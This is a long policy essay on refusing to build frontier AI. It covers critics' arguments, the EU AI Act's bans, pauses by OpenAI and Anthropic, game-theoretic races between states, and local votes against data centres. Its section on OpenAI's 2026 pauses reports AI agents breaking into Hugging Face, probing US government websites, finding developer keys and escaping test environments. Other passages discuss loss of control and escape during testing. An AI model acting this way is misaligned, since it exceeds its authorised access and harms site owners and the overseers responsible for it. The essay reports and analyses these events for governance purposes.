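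The people who refuse in these cases are usually identifiable. The staff of the sickle cell clinic knew that Sethe Hart had said no, and could stop asking or at least respect her answer. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings that millions of people had helped to make. A man who once uploaded a subtitled cooking video may be among them, but he doesn't know it and OpenAI has probably never heard of him, so nobody can ask him or respect his refusal.

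The tradition also assumes that people can opt out. The visual artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to abstain from generative AI, but employers and the makers of their creative software increasingly pressed them to use it, and some had to use it against their wishes. Clients' and employers' preferences varied a great deal, so whether an artist could abstain came to depend on whom they worked for.

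Finally, many cases for not building rest on the assumption that a technology mainly harms the people who use it. Churchgoers who disliked the note-taking device could leave it at home. A woman can't protect herself this way from a "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of her into a realistic nude. Euronews reports that people have downloaded such apps more than 705 million times, and that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, generated millions of sexual images of women and children without consent. Campaigners against police software had already dealt with harm to people who never used it, but those people lived in cities that could ban it, whereas the program that makes the woman's picture may be in another country.

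When these assumptions fail, refusal by an individual or a town protects fewer people. The reasons for refusing are still as good, and the case for a law gets stronger, because a legislature can act for people who cannot find each other.

### What carries over

The principle that the builder should bear the burden of proof transfers best to frontier models. Wang and colleagues apply it to systems that predict a person's future. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) applies it to AI companions, which it wants regulators to treat like medicines, with approval before sale and recalls for those already on the market. A 2025 California bill would have kept minors from using any companion "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The governor vetoed it. Barnett and Scher likewise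 want no systems that could lead to extinction until there is "justified confidence" in a good outcome.

The maker of a companion could meet the burden and win approval by running a trial with older teenagers and publishing the results. There is no agreed test for showing that a superintelligent system is safe, so the same rule would in practice halt its development until somebody invented one. Supporters of a halt may be content with that, but they should say openly that the rule would act as a ban.

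Benjamin's idea of a legitimate "no", that an institution should expect some people to decline and should not punish them, also applies here. Guest, Suarez and colleagues apply it to universities in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a 2025 position paper. A 2026 Leiden University notice for a seminar on the paper, published under the same title, gives the example of software updates that add chatbots without anyone's consent. Guest and colleagues complain that universities don't count rejecting AI as a valid position. A university can fix this without settling any question about frontier models, by letting lecturers teach without AI and buying software that lets them switch the chatbot off.

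Some critics also refuse to accept that AI is inevitable. Olivia Guest, the paper's lead author, calls inevitability a marketing frame in Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*. Taylor and colleagues compare the artists they interviewed to the Luddites, as workers who recognised that the future on offer was not meant for them. Pause advocates agree that AI is not inevitable, since a halt makes sense only if people can choose one. But even if all developers could stop together, one that stops alone may be replaced. Showing that people chose the race to larger models gives them a reason to seek a joint decision, but doesn't bring one about.

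### A broad no, or limits on uses

Some scholars turn these principles into a broad refusal. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan argues that AI's harms follow from how it works and whom it serves. He thinks better data would not fix them, because sorting people by statistical patterns suits institutions that want to ration help and manage the poor. He wants councils of workers and residents to decide which technologies to accept. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) treats "AI" as a marketing label for several unrelated kinds of automation. It advises readers to question companies' claims about AI, ridicule the worst ones and refuse the products.

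Guest and colleagues confine their refusal to universities. They fear that students will not learn to write and think critically, and that research funded by AI companies will distort science as tobacco money once did. They finish by comparing AI to smoking, in a passage that Cognitive Bleed's *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation* quotes. In their comparison, individuals can quit and also demand regulation of the industry, and in time both together might lead to a ban.

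The comparison with smoking bans supports less than it seems to. Governments banned smoking in public places largely because smoke harms bystanders, and by then they had good measurements of the harm. Tobacco companies went on making cigarettes. A similar rule for AI would keep it out of some rooms and tasks but would not stop companies from building the next model.

Critics object that the paper treats all AI use as uncritical. Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a blog post its author wrote with help from ChatGPT, argues that careful use can speed up learning and make science fairer. Cognitive Bleed grants that the concerns are real but argues that abstinence fails. The studies of blind users and of students tutored by AI support the critics, at least for some uses. But Guest and colleagues also object to who decides, and a tool's usefulness doesn't answer that objection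 if nobody asked the staff and students who now have to work with it.

Bender's slides from 2023 take a narrower approach than her book. They ask when, if ever, synthetic text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable", and give criteria for a good use:

- Only the form of the language matters, or somebody can check the content thoroughly and efficiently.
- Fluent wording would not mislead anyone.
- Somebody can identify and filter out bias and hateful content.
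- The task doesn't need originality, so there is little risk of plagiarism.
- The developer built the model with fair labour and without stealing data.

Bender thinks that practice partners for language learners, characters in computer games, short emails and searches for a forgotten word might be acceptable uses of language models, but she asks whether even these are worth the environmental and social harm. She rules out search engines that answer in prose, and suggests that one that is 95% accurate may be more dangerous than one that is 70% accurate, presumably because people would stop checking the more accurate one's answers.

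These criteria separate cases well. A talking shopkeeper in a game passes, while the companion for ten-year-olds fails because a child may take its fluent affection for the real thing. A computer-checked proof meets the criterion on checking as well as anything could but fails the one on originality. That criterion needs revising, because Bender gave the lecture before AI systems could do such work, and a system that finds a new proof is hardly plagiarising it. The last criterion concerns the model rather than the use. Applied strictly, it can turn a list of limits into a broad refusal, because cases like Anthropic's pirated books would rule out many leading models for every purpose.

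Both positions differ from a pause on larger models, which would leave current chatbots in the universities that Guest and colleagues want to protect. A university ban on chatbots would not stop developers from training new models.

### What the EU forbids

European law has taken the narrower path. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts systems by risk and prohibits nine practices outright, which the European Commission lists:

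- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- sorting people by their biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics;
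- live biometric identification by police in public places;
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Campaigners against surveillance had demanded several of these bans for years. Most forbid a particular use, while the ban on scraping forbids a way of getting data. Some apply only in certain settings. An employer may not use software to read its workers' emotions, but a border agency may, under rules for "high-risk" systems that start in December 2027. A school may also buy software that marks exams, because it is in the same high-risk class.

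The last prohibition, on nudification, took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) sets out its terms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Three of those conditions also appear in the Planned Parenthood model that the *Manifest-No* adopted. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system for this purpose, or if its general system lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without major technical changes. Users break it only if they set out to make such material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

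The second condition matters most for frontier AI because it covers a general product such as Grok without banning the model itself. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amendment that added the ban, suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Its preamble also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The law instead restricts what companies may sell and how people may use that ability.

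The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, concludes that the amendment as a whole weakens the Act. That conclusion is fair because legislators delayed a good deal of ordinary regulation, though they also added one refusal.

The EU puts the burden of proof on those who want new bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the AI Act's list of banned practices, requires substantial evidence of an especially harmful practice that neither the list nor other EU law covers. Most member states at the consultation saw no need for changes, and slightly more than 10% of the 547 other respondents proposed additional bans. The Commission decided to keep monitoring AI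 companions, noting that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation may already cover the worst of them. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide, gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

None of the nine bans forbids training a more capable model. Developers of general-purpose models must follow transparency and copyright rules, and those whose models may pose "systemic risks" must assess and reduce them. The Commission can evaluate such models, order corrections and impose fines. But the Act doesn't cover research, development and prototyping before release, according to the Commission. That exemption suits nudification apps, which cause harm once somebody uses them, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, because a model can escape during testing, before it goes on the market.

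## Does one developer's refusal slow frontier AI?

The EU's AI Act lets a company train a more capable model, but the company can still refuse. Whether its refusal slows frontier AI depends mostly on replaceability, the extent to which others do the work it refuses to do.

### How much others replace

A rough estimate takes one multiplication:

net reduction = the refuser's share of the work × the fraction that others do not replace

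Suppose a developer that does 25% of frontier development stops, and its rivals replace 80% of that work by hiring its researchers, renting its computing power and winning its customers. Total frontier development then falls by 5% (25% × 20%). If rivals could get few extra chips and replaced only 30%, it would fall by 17.5%. Nobody has measured the replaced fraction for frontier AI. It probably grows with time, since rivals can do little in the first week but can build data centres within a few years.

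The formula measures the total amount of work. People who fear losing control of AI care more about when somebody first builds a dangerous model, and that date depends most on the leading developer. Suppose the leader would finish such a model in January and the next developer in May. If the leader stops, the model arrives in May, a delay of four months. The delay will be shorter if the leader's former staff and customers help the second developer speed up. It could be longer only if the second developer had depended on the leader, for instance by copying its methods. If the third-place developer stops, the date does not move unless the leader had been hurrying to stay ahead of it.

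### Project Maven

The best-known refusal by AI workers shows how a developer that refuses gets replaced. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify vehicles and people in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees learned of this in 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract after it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

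The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and Palantir took over much of the work. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Others eventually did nearly all the work Google had declined, so any employee who hoped to keep machine learning out of drone warfare did not succeed. The protest did change what Google itself did for several years, which was all that some signers wanted.

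### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has stopped training its newest models at least twice. The first pause followed the July disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and, in another case, took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

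Three days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

New models from OpenAI and Google led the rankings by mid-November, so the frontier kept advancing, though nobody can say how far it would have advanced without the pauses. The pauses may still have been worthwhile because OpenAI's agents were getting out of their test environments, and no rival could undo the benefit of keeping them switched off until OpenAI had better safeguards.

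### Five developers, one exception

If one developer can't stop frontier AI development, perhaps all of them together can, but a joint refusal is fragile when each developer decides alone. If five developers could each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is only about 59% (0.9⁵). For that joint chance to reach 90%, each developer would need about a 98% chance of holding back.

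The problem would remain even if every developer meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group whose members care only about the common good, where any one member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the step would help. Some estimates are too high, and the member with the highest one acts, so the group takes the step more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less. In AI, four developers could correctly judge a model too dangerous to build, and it would still be built if a fifth misjudged the danger. Real developers also want to make money, which makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead.

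Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. A developer that thinks its model is safe would treat the doubts of the other four as evidence and hold back. But the rule also restrains people who are right when everyone else is wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. That is a serious objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it carries less weight when a step is irreversible. Society can usually recover from one person's ordinary mistake but might not recover from losing control of an AI system.

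The curse is also much milder for refusers. If an engineer wrongly refuses to work on a harmless model, little is lost because someone else will do the work, though this also means her refusal has little effect when she is right.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, once said that it might pause training on its own. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. If the safeguards fell behind, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this exception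 to cover a rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, giving replaceability as the reason. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since tests could neither rule out dangerous biological abilities nor prove them. Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

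Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals would replace most of its work and that their work is more dangerous. Suppose again that a developer does 25% of the work and rivals replace 80% of that, or 20 points. If the rivals are twice as risky for the same amount of work, the refusal removes 25 units of risk and adds 40. If they are equally risky, it removes 25 and adds 20, so stopping helps a little. At 80% replacement, stopping increases total risk only if the rivals are more than 1.25 times as risky. Anthropic's rivals may be that much riskier, but every developer has a motive to believe this about its own rivals. If all five believe they are the careful one, at least four are mistaken and none of them stops.

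Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now put no value on any AI company's promises. Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the change at first but came to accept it, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they had never thought it likely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But a company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

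*The MisAnthropic Statement* renewed the dispute on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signers include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

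Anthropic announced and explained the change on the day it took effect, so "quietly" is unfair, but "weakened" is accurate for the pause pledge. Anthropic has probably become less likely to stop alone, because its share sale raised more than $81 billion from buyers who would lose money if it stopped.

### Reasons to refuse anyway

The formula takes other developers' behaviour as given, while several arguments for refusing rest on the hope of changing it.

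Giving up revenue by refusing to build AI is a more credible signal that a company believes AI is dangerous than saying so. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have been credible for this reason and could have prompted others to act together. OpenAI's pauses are a partial test. They gave weight to its later call for shared limits but did not persuade the US government, since President Trump said that same week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

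Refusals can also spread as a norm. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU also drew on these frameworks. But the companies copied a way of assessing risk, which costs them much less than halting development. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will lower their commitments because Anthropic lowered its own.

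Staff have leverage that companies lack because their employer needs them, and they can bargain by threatening to leave, much as Hollywood's writers bargained by striking. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) connects OpenAI's talk of slowing down to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the company's own security disclosures. The break-ins may have mattered more than the resignations, but the resignations made it harder for OpenAI to treat the break-ins as a technical matter.

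The 80% figure also understates how hard leading researchers are to replace. Suppose only 200 people know how to run the largest training jobs. If ten of them quit and developers need a year to train substitutes, the field loses close to 5% of that expertise for the year. The effect disappears if the ten go to work for a competitor, and it may shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Other refusers don't claim to slow anything. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If he declines, a keener chemist will take it. By the formula, George should accept and work slowly. Williams objected that this asks George to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation that other people's plans have already settled. This is a good reason for an engineer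 to turn down a job. It is a weaker reason for a company, whose shareholders and staff do not share one conscience, and refusing on these grounds gives the rest of the world no extra time.

### "We stop if you stop"

A conditional commitment is a promise to refuse if others do too. A developer that makes one gives up much less than it would by stopping alone, because it doesn't fall behind. The commitment also makes the developers' decisions depend on each other, so the 59% calculation, which assumed independent decisions, no longer applies.

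Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains two such promises to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, which is about as long as a leader's delay can hold back the frontier. If all its competitors near that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most.

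The wording of such promises matters, because if every developer promises to stop after the others have stopped, nobody goes first. Treaties avoid this by setting how many states must ratify them before they take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, once 65 states had ratified it. The requirement can also be too demanding. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and because some of them have held out, it has never taken effect.

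On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading developers accept limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared limits cautious companies would fall behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

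They would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Scores are easy to compare if everyone uses the same text. But further training can make a model a much more capable agent without improving its predictions, so a limit on perplexity could miss some of the danger.

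OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so its proposal is not a halt. Constantin notes that it leaves open where the first limit lies, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a developer can support the proposal without changing what it does. An agreement among competitors to build less might also break antitrust law. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* raised this obstacle in September, when Altman first spoke to staff about coordinating with rivals. Governments could remove both obstacles. Barnett and Scher want them to build an "Off Switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. They argue that even people who see no need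 for a halt now should want one to be possible.

### Would rival states stop?

Governments face the same problem with each other. Critics of a moratorium say a state gains by racing whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that this is true only if states think losing control of AI would be fairly mild. Two of them hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

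In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. A winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. A catastrophe does both states a harm of size C. The 15% figure draws on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. When there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

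Their formulas give these average payoffs to a state facing an equally capable rival:

| C | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.57 | Pause 0.06, race 0.28 | Race |
| 3 | Pause 0.50, race 0.33 | Pause −0.19, race −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | Pause 0.50, race −0.53 | Pause −1.04, race −1.08 | Pause |

When C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and the critics are right that both states race. This holds until C reaches about 1.6. From there to about 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does, so "we stop if you stop" benefits both, provided each believes the other. Above 8.9, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. If losing the race is less bad, with the loser still getting 0.3, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

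Unequal states can get stuck in another way. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the state behind races, because racing is its best chance to overtake. By refusing alone, the leader gives the more reckless state a chance to get ahead, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears among companies.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win the prize, and two pausing states are as likely to gain it as two racing ones, without the risk. That describes slow, perfectly safe development better than it describes a ban. Under a real ban, both states would give up the prize for as long as the ban lasted, so C would have to be higher for pausing to be the better choice.

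Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplify by having the states choose only once, agree on C, and each act like a single person who faces no elections. They expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also say that self-interest may not be enough to sustain one, since states might have no way to verify that the others have stopped.

They think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries set up. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Condon reports that in September 2026 Trump dismissed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States is "leading China by a lot". In the model, the leader loses less by pausing when its lead is big, so his reason favors slowing down unless he also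 thinks a catastrophe unlikely or mild. He does believe that fears about AI are overblown. That same week he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, which could help each side learn how bad the other thinks a catastrophe would be.

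## Can towns that refuse data centres limit frontier AI?

If one AI company gives up some work, its rivals can do much of it, and countries may not trust each other enough to stop together. But every developer needs buildings for its chips, and in the United States a town or county often decides whether a company may build one there. Many towns and counties refused in 2026. Whether their refusals slow the development of the most capable models depends on how developers respond.

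### What voters decided

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centres. Voters also favoured limits in six earlier local votes that year.

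The 40 results vary a good deal in strength. In 27 of them, voters approved a measure:

- **Full bans:** five, of which three were in Ohio.
- **Partial bans:** twelve, mostly in Ohio. Some ban only large data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four Ohio communities that banned those using more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 25,000 homes.
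- **Moratoriums:** three, all in Maine and all for six months.
- **Voter approval:** two. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.
- **Other measures:** two zoning rules, one demand for financial guarantees, and two non-binding statements of opposition.

In the other 13, voters defeated a proposal that favoured data centres. Seven of those votes were non-binding, bringing the total to nine of the 40 results.

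Ballots tend to be held where people are already fighting a project, so the results exaggerate how united the country is against data centres. But polls also show broad opposition. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, and Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, reports that more than 70% of Americans oppose building one nearby.

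Officials have also imposed moratoriums. S&P Global reports that on 14 July New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes a moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031, although no company had proposed a specific project there.

### Counting the stopped projects

The most quoted figures come from three private trackers, which count different things. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes quarterly totals in reports such as *Q1 2026* (2026). Sightline Climate, a market research firm now called Currence, follows large projects from announcement to opening. Carbon Direct, a climate company now called Relae, tracks only AI projects that ran into local opposition. Gutierrez (2026) explains its method in *Community Opposition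 to AI Data Centers*.

| Tracker | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, added together | 75 worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and 45 worth $68 billion in the second |
| Sightline Climate | Delays from any cause, among projects above 50 megawatts; cancellations separately | 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 likely to be late; nine cancellations by February |
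| Carbon Direct | AI projects that opposition stopped or stalled | 46 between January 2024 and mid-May 2026 |

Data Center Watch's totals are the least useful for measuring refusal, because they count a project delayed by three months the same as one that is cancelled. In its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, only $18 billion of the $64 billion had been blocked outright. Sightline Climate includes delays caused by shortages of power and equipment, which have nothing to do with residents. Carbon Direct comes closest to measuring refusal, but 14 of its 46 projects had only stalled. All the dollar figures are amounts that developers announced, not money they had spent.

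The rise in data centre cancellations is clearer than their total number. Carbon Direct found six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Carbon Direct counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of those 16 by denying an application or changing the zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Withdrawal had been the most common outcome among the 46 earlier cancellations.

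### Project Flo

Google's Project Flo in semi-rural Franklin Township, Indiana, shows how such a withdrawal happens. Google wanted to build a data centre there worth about $1 billion, and for nearly six months the public knew only the name of a shell company. A resident's request for public records led a reporter at the local broadcaster WFYI to identify Google on 1 July 2025. Residents who were already worried about farmland, water and energy were now also angry about the secrecy. Crowds chanted "Sellouts!" at a development commission's vote in August and "Go away, Google!" outside the City-County Council in September.

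Google withdrew minutes before the council's decisive vote. A denial would have barred it from reapplying for a year, but by withdrawing it could return after three months.

It is harder to establish whether the planned capacity moved elsewhere, because Google builds in many places and has no duty to announce that one site replaces another. A refusal also may not be final. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer returned with new promises on water after two defeats, and the council turned it down again. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

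### What residents object to

Gutierrez sorts residents' objections into five groups, and a typical campaign raises three or four of them:

- Data centres use a lot of water and strain roads and the electricity grid.
- They replace farmland and spoil the character of rural places.
- They may harm health through noise and through pollution from gas plants on the site.
- They may raise household power bills.
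- Developers hide who they are and what they will use.

Secrecy was the most consistent complaint in the seven cases Gutierrez studied closely, although press coverage mentions water most often. Officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, or developers had used shell companies, as Google did. These complaints show distrust of AI companies as neighbours, which is different from distrust of AI.

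None of the five groups concerns AI itself, though Denning lists AI's threat to jobs among people's reasons. Data Center Watch's first report found that opposition was "largely motivated by local concerns". That finding may be out of date, because Data Center Watch had identified 142 opposition groups then and 843 by mid-2026. Still, there is little evidence that many campaigners are trying to stop the development of more capable models.

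When a town refuses a data centre, the site is unavailable for training whether the town objects to water use or to superintelligence. The motive matters later, because a developer can often meet a local objection. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. A plant like that might change the vote of a resident who fears for the wells, but it would not address a fear of losing control of AI.

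### Where the capacity goes

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that refusals have barely changed what companies build. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction from filings and satellite images. In the six months to June, the firm's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for space that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5%.

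They give three reasons. Moratoriums mostly arise where developers had planned little. In Maine, for example, developers were planning less than five megawatts when the governor vetoed a statewide ban. Most cancelled projects had no equipment on order. And when a town looks likely to refuse, experienced developers withdraw, then redesign the project or move it to a friendlier place, often one where they already own land.

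SemiAnalysis sells its own dataset, so it has a reason to play down other counts, and its article names no project that moved. But figures from the property company CBRE support the general picture. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) reports a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in North America's main markets in the first half of 2026, up 24.8% from a year earlier.

Neither figure is a good test of the refusals of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so a project that a town refuses now might not have opened until about 2030. Any effect on capacity would appear then.

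Their best example also shows that opposition can affect a leading developer. Oracle is planning a campus in New Mexico for Stargate, its joint venture with OpenAI and SoftBank. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on its proposed gas turbines and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but those still needed a gas pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects no power there before 2029. Organised opposition slowed each step, though residents did not cause all of the delay.

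Relocation also changes who lives beside the data centres. The communities that won were close to the national average in race and income. Only four of Carbon Direct's 46 projects were in places that US environmental rules would flag for a high share of people of colour, and only two in places flagged for low incomes. If developers move to wherever opposition is weakest, poorer towns may end up with the projects that better-organised ones refused.

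A town's rule also applies only within its borders. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, but the moratorium doesn't apply to that project. A state can stop developers from moving to another town within the state, and a national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats now want, would leave only foreign sites. Developers could use those sites for training in particular, since training doesn't need to happen near customers. Nobody seems to have measured how much capacity American refusals have pushed abroad. Residents of other countries may refuse too, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) notes that Data Center Watch now tracks opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

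### How much computing power the frontier needs

Suppose local refusals remove 10% of the computing power that developers had planned, and developers build four fifths of it elsewhere. By the replaceability formula, the planned total falls by 2%, and a company then has to decide what to cut.

A company can use the chips in a data centre to train new models, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and a town that refuses a data centre has no say in which of these is cut back. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable when nothing restrains it, and 20% under an agreed slowdown. Real companies also choose how to divide their computing power, and one racing its rivals would probably protect its research and raise prices or limit use instead. Refusals could then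 make chatbots more expensive for the people who rely on them without delaying the next model, at least until the lost revenue began to hurt research.

Advances in frontier AI may not each need a much larger training site, so towns' refusals may limit them less directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting ability out of the same computing power. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

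That amount of training might fit under the Ohio size caps. Suppose a recent chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A 25-megawatt data centre could power 12,500 such chips, and together they would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 93 days.

But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips, and Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this research computing explains much of the company's recent speed-up, and that this finding strengthens the case for rules that restrict research computing. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

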